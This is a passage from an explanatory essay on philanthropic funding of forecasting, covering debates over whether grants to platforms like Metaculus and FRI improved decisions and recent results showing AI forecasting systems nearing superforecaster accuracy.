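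Sempere pointed to Kalshi and Polymarket as a better model. Both run programmes for outside developers with weekly competitions, so people find out quickly whether anyone values their work. But the developers end up building what suits the two companies. He proposed a permanent hackathon for public goods, where any project that looked promising enough would be granted, within a week, about $10,000 a year for upkeep and modest growth. He would also use his newsletter to find users for new projects.

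This is close to what he had liked about the Future Fund, but a bad choice would waste much less money. He also had some practice, since the newsletter gave out small grants in 2022. The first was $5,000 to Clay Graubard, a founder of Global Guessing. The budget for the AI call could have supported at least 800 such projects for a year. But $10,000 would not cover a salary in most rich countries. Sempere lives in Paraguay, where he says $7,500 hires a decent worker for a year.

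His other proposal, in *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, is far larger. He imagined 100 questions about the future of AI on Polymarket, each with $1 million of liquidity. Liquidity in a prediction market is money available to take the other side of a trade. More liquidity lets a well-informed person bet more before the price moves against them, so they can earn more by researching the question. Sempere thought such markets would force both AI sceptics and enthusiasts to adjust when they were wrong.

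The $100 million is more than twice what Open Philanthropy had given to forecasting by late 2025. Not all of it would be spent, because the liquidity provider gets back whatever better-informed traders do not win. Sempere still did not consider this the most efficient use of $100 million. He preferred to strengthen a few selected organisations for less money, and thought the advantage of the Polymarket idea was that it could absorb a lot of money.

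He also suggested tying money to the forecasts. A donor could promise $100 million for the response to an AI-enabled cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage, and release it in stages as a trusted forecast of such an attack reached 5%, 50% and 75%. A donor who doubts the threat could still make the promise, since it would cost little if the probability stayed low.

One reader objected that markets can't give accurate odds on human extinction, because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. People who expect extinction have no reason to trade, so the price comes out too low. The objection doesn't apply to a question about a $1 billion cyberattack, because the winners could still be paid afterward.

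## Whether the spending improved decisions

Donors paid for forecasting because they expected it to lead to better decisions. Sempere described three ways a project could do good, and some are much easier to check than others. If a company sells bets or hedges, its sales show that people want them. If a website publishes odds to put pressure on governments, checking whether it worked requires finding an official who saw the odds and acted differently. Tools for decision-makers, which Sempere preferred, are the most direct way to influence a decision, but outsiders rarely see what happens inside an organisation.

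### Sempere's verdicts in 2022

Sempere thought Good Judgment's forecasts had probably influenced its subscribers and the clients who commissioned them, and that its training had probably improved clients' decisions a little. He was less confident about INFER and more confident about the Swift Centre, but he did not name a decision that any of the three had changed.

Only Epoch, the research group on AI progress, got a number. Open Philanthropy, whose decisions Sempere thought Epoch had informed, had given about $80 million in 2021 to reduce risks from advanced AI. If Epoch's research made that giving 5% better, it would be worth

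$80 million × 0.05 = $4 million a year

Epoch had received about $2 million in grants, so at that rate it would repay them in six months. But Sempere assumes the 5% without giving evidence for it. The 5% also applies to the whole $80 million, so if Epoch's research was relevant to only a fifth of the grants, it would have to make those grants 25% better to produce the same gain. If it made them only 5% better, the gain would be $800,000 a year, and repaying the $2 million would take two and a half years.

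### The exchange of 2024

When Open Philanthropy announced its forecasting programme in February 2024, the forecaster Eli Lifland, who later helped write the AI scenario *AI 2027*, commented that he thought most of the funder's forecasting grants had done much less good per dollar than its AI safety grants. Metaculus and INFER in particular seemed to him "underwhelming on publicly observable impact per dollar". He allowed that they might privately influence decision-makers, but doubted that this made up the difference. He did not count Epoch as forecasting, which would exclude the survey's only worked estimate of social value.

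Another commenter complained that the money had gone overwhelmingly to community sites like Manifold and Metaculus. He had seen nothing like three small teams being paid to compete on questions about AI timelines. Open Philanthropy replied that this was partly true, but that it had never funded Manifold and that one of its largest grants had gone to FRI, which isn't a platform. It also confirmed that it had made past grants partly to inform its own decisions. That is a sensible aim for an organisation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Open Philanthropy was well placed to check whether the grants had achieved it, but its reply gave no example of a grant that a forecast had changed.

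### The case for stopping

On 25 April 2026, two months after Coefficient Giving announced the end of its forecasting fund, Marcus Abramovitch published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* on the EA Forum. Abramovitch had been the top-ranked trader on Manifold for about a year and had made a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket, so he stood to gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

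He argues that EA funders have spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and that after that much spending the benefits should be visible but aren't. Some funders defend speculative grants as "hits-based giving", in which a few large successes make up for many failures, and he says this approach also requires them to stop when the successes don't come.

Abramovitch's figure of $100 million looks too high. Open Philanthropy's grants, the Future Fund's and the smaller ones in the survey add up to a little over $50 million. That total excludes private investment in Manifold and grants from Founders Pledge, which has made many forecasting grants, according to one of its employees. Defining forecasting broadly enough to include research groups like Epoch would bring the total closer to $100 million. Abramovitch told a critic on the forum LessWrong that he might still tally every grant.

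Abramovitch's post also got some details wrong. It listed the Swift Centre among groups that had received millions, but someone from the centre replied that it had not, and that it earned most of its income from projects for paying clients. Abramovitch said he had used totals from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets and promised a correction.

The denial also conflicts with Sempere's survey, which lists $2 million from the Future Fund for the Swift Centre. Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, described the platform's EA funding as "pretty minimal", but the survey lists at least $838,000. Both entries include large Future Fund grants, so some of that money may never have arrived.

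Still, the argument works almost as well with $50 million. It depends much more on whether there are results.

### What FRI could point to

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, wrote the longest reply, *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026). He shared many of Abramovitch's concerns, but argued that Tetlock's early work was largely academic and that serious attempts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers had begun only in the last few years. FRI was a little over three years old. That is a reasonable defence of FRI, but a weaker one of Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy had supported since 2019.

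Abramovitch had compared forecasting with campaigns that freed hundreds of millions of hens from cages and with a malaria charity that has saved about 200,000 lives. Rosenberg thought it was fairer to compare it with think tanks and public research groups like Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread thinly and hard to measure. Rosenberg seems right, but his comparison shows only that the benefits of forecasting may be no worse documented than those of other research that donors support. He had found most attempts to evaluate think tanks disappointing.

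As evidence, he said FRI had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which are their own rules on what safeguards they need as their models become more capable. It had also advised senior US national security officials, who took an interest when its benchmark suggested that AI forecasters might soon catch up with the best humans. He could not give details of this work. FRI had also presented to agencies including the Congressional Budget Office and the British science and technology department, and its research appears in the International AI Safety Report, *The Economist* and *The New York Times*.

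Citations and presentations show that people have seen the research, but not that it changed their decisions. FRI's confidential work could matter much more, but the public can't verify that. Rosenberg later explained that FRI mainly shares the details with its funders, who assess them. Open Philanthropy raised FRI's funding in 2025, so it was presumably satisfied at the time.

The best public example is Open Philanthropy's call for better AI benchmarks, which followed FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament predicted risks to humanity and debated them. They expected AI models to reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their forecasts suggested that this progress would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. The published call cites the tournament, and Rosenberg says people told FRI that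 the tournament had played a role.

This partly confirms Sempere's guess in the survey that work by Tetlock's group on existential risk could guide large organisations. Open Philanthropy had also described this kind of use in 2024. But a funder made the decision in response to research it had paid for, and it is unclear how different the decision would have been without the tournament.

Forecasters' influence can also make decisions worse. One reader argued that superforecasters' advice might have weakened AI companies' policies, because superforecasters in the tournament gave only a 1% chance of human extinction from AI, which he considered far too low. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. He conceded that both groups have often underestimated progress in AI.

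### Other uses, and other objections

Vivalt's example came from outside AI. Economists calculate how many participants an experiment needs from the size of the effect they expect, and Vivalt now uses forecasts to estimate that size every time. Small effects require much larger samples, so a bad guess wastes money on a study that is too large, or on one too small to detect the effect. In her team's data, averaging several people's forecasts reduced the mean squared error by about 60%, and simple adjustments removed about 60% of what was left, for a total reduction of about 84%.

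This benefit is modest but real, and it fits the route Sempere preferred, because the forecast goes straight into a calculation that somebody has to make anyway. Vivalt didn't know of any randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions more generally, but she was planning one.

The Swift Centre described similar work in government. It said it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy, and that one of its staff was about to join an influential committee to help it forecast. It agreed with Abramovitch that forecasting had received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things, namely platforms and research. It thought donors had never properly funded the work of helping institutions use forecasts, which is a service it sells.

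The Founders Pledge employee, a superforecaster, took a middle position. He doubted that further gains in precision were worth funding, since he knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. But he had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, and almost everyone he interviewed valued the process of forecasting more than the numbers it produced. To write a forecasting question, people have to say exactly what they disagree about and what would change their minds.

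These distinctions weaken the argument that donors should stop funding forecasting because it has produced no hits so far. Past failures are a reason to expect less from the next grant, but a donor still has to judge that grant separately. Poor results from a public platform are a good reason not to fund another platform, as Abramovitch's critics mostly conceded, but they are little evidence about whether an adviser in a ministry would be useful.

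Critics also questioned the people defending the field. Abramovitch told Rosenberg that it is hard to persuade someone of something when their job depends on not believing it. Another commenter found the defence circular because people in and around forecasting kept vouching for its importance. This commenter added that little of Rosenberg's reply would remain without the arguments about AI, so donors should compare FRI with other AI safety work. Rosenberg accepted the comparison, since most of FRI's funding had gone to AI projects. He also agreed that it wasn't enough to say forecasts had influenced a policy.

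Nearly every defender disclosed a conflict of interest, which is a reason to discount their general praise and claims that nobody can check. The conflicts matter less for the benchmark call, which anyone can read.

Supporters also argue that forecasting helps to find talented people. They mention Joel Becker, another former top trader on Manifold, who joined the AI evaluation group METR, and a lawyer who got work with Epoch through a strong record on Metaculus. Abramovitch replied that the lawyer had used a forecasting record to get a forecasting job. It is also hard to say whether Becker's success owed anything to Manifold, because able people tend to do well at several things.

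Even if the screening works, it doesn't have to cost millions. In the LessWrong discussion of Abramovitch's post, Lifland described a yearly survey in which hundreds of people forecast AI progress, partly to find out who is most accurate. He logged 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guessed that others had spent 20 to 60 hours in total. He still considered running it a borderline decision.

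### The Cassandra problem

In December 2025, Sempere wrote in the Forecasting newsletter that a forecast, however accurate, achieves nothing unless it reaches people in a setting where they will use it. He called this the "Cassandra problem", after the prophetess in Greek myth whose true predictions nobody believed. He had come to value distribution and support for decision-makers, and had started posting more on Twitter as a result.

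The evidence on accuracy supports him. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, so events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. But there were systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. Calibration is also a limited test, because a forecaster can pass it by always quoting the historical average. Still, the result suggests that inaccuracy isn't the main reason officials don't use the odds.

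Abramovitch drew the opposite lesson from the same gap. He argued that powerful people have heard of Kalshi and Polymarket by now, and would already be using the odds if they were useful for decisions. But useful things often spread slowly without a push, as seat belts did. Still, the lack of use suggests that publishing odds isn't enough to put pressure on governments, as some had hoped. The clearest success for public odds may be in journalism. A reader in the LessWrong discussion recalled that prominent outlets gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016, and credited prediction markets with the more sensible figures they publish today. This is one reader's impression, and it concerns news coverage, not policy.

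By April 2026 Sempere was worried that because prediction markets struggle to connect with real decisions, "they may fall into the temptation of becoming a casino". He contrasted them with the stock market, where buying a stake in a young company gives it money and so helps decide what happens to it. A bet on Kalshi usually doesn't affect the event being predicted.

### AI forecasters

Part of the argument about human platforms may soon be out of date, because AI systems now produce similar forecasts for a few dollars. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would get half as many colds by 2040. It estimated 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. They could all be wrong, but Alexander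 thought a human team would need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars to answer such a question.

Metaculus runs the most useful test of accuracy, because a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series of scores.

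| Tournament | Bot team's score against the humans |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 94% of the time. Four of the ten humans still beat every individual bot. The change was faster than Metaculus expected. Its review from earlier in the year, *AI forecasting in 2026*, had projected that simple bots, which lack the extra software the best ones use, would pass the top humans around June 2027.

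The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July, finding several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and update. It also objected that the questions were unlike those its clients ask, and that an earlier model's forecasts had correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but these objections are sensible. The Metaculus results address the one about old data, since the humans there make new forecasts each season. The objection about question type still applies, because Metaculus also uses short-term questions.

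Some forecasters have changed their minds about how well AI can forecast. De Neufville had written that the best models couldn't compete with top humans on social and political questions, but a year later, in August, he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He was then working with an AI forecasting company. In November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on standard questions.

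This makes it hard for donors to justify funding a general human forecasting platform as a source of probabilities. Open Philanthropy's last platform grant to Metaculus was $2.75 million, which would buy about 340,000 AI forecasts at $8 each. AI systems may get some of their accuracy from copying human market prices, but Kalshi and Polymarket don't need donations to supply those prices, at least on popular subjects.

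There is a better case for paying people to do what AI systems can't yet do reliably, and to test those systems. Policymakers usually want conditional forecasts, such as how much crime would rise if a city cut its police budget. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them in about late 2025. Alexander reports that FRI is now also using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to study forecasts of cause and effect. In the game, unlike in a real election, researchers can go back to a saved point, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

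Forecasts about AI are also weak, which matters because AI is the subject on which EA funders most want advice. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, and it solved one within months.

Making forecasts cheap doesn't ensure that people believe them. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. His movement was putting much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. The systems gave estimates of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander admitted to an "uh oh" moment, but decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, and kept his hopes for the treaty.
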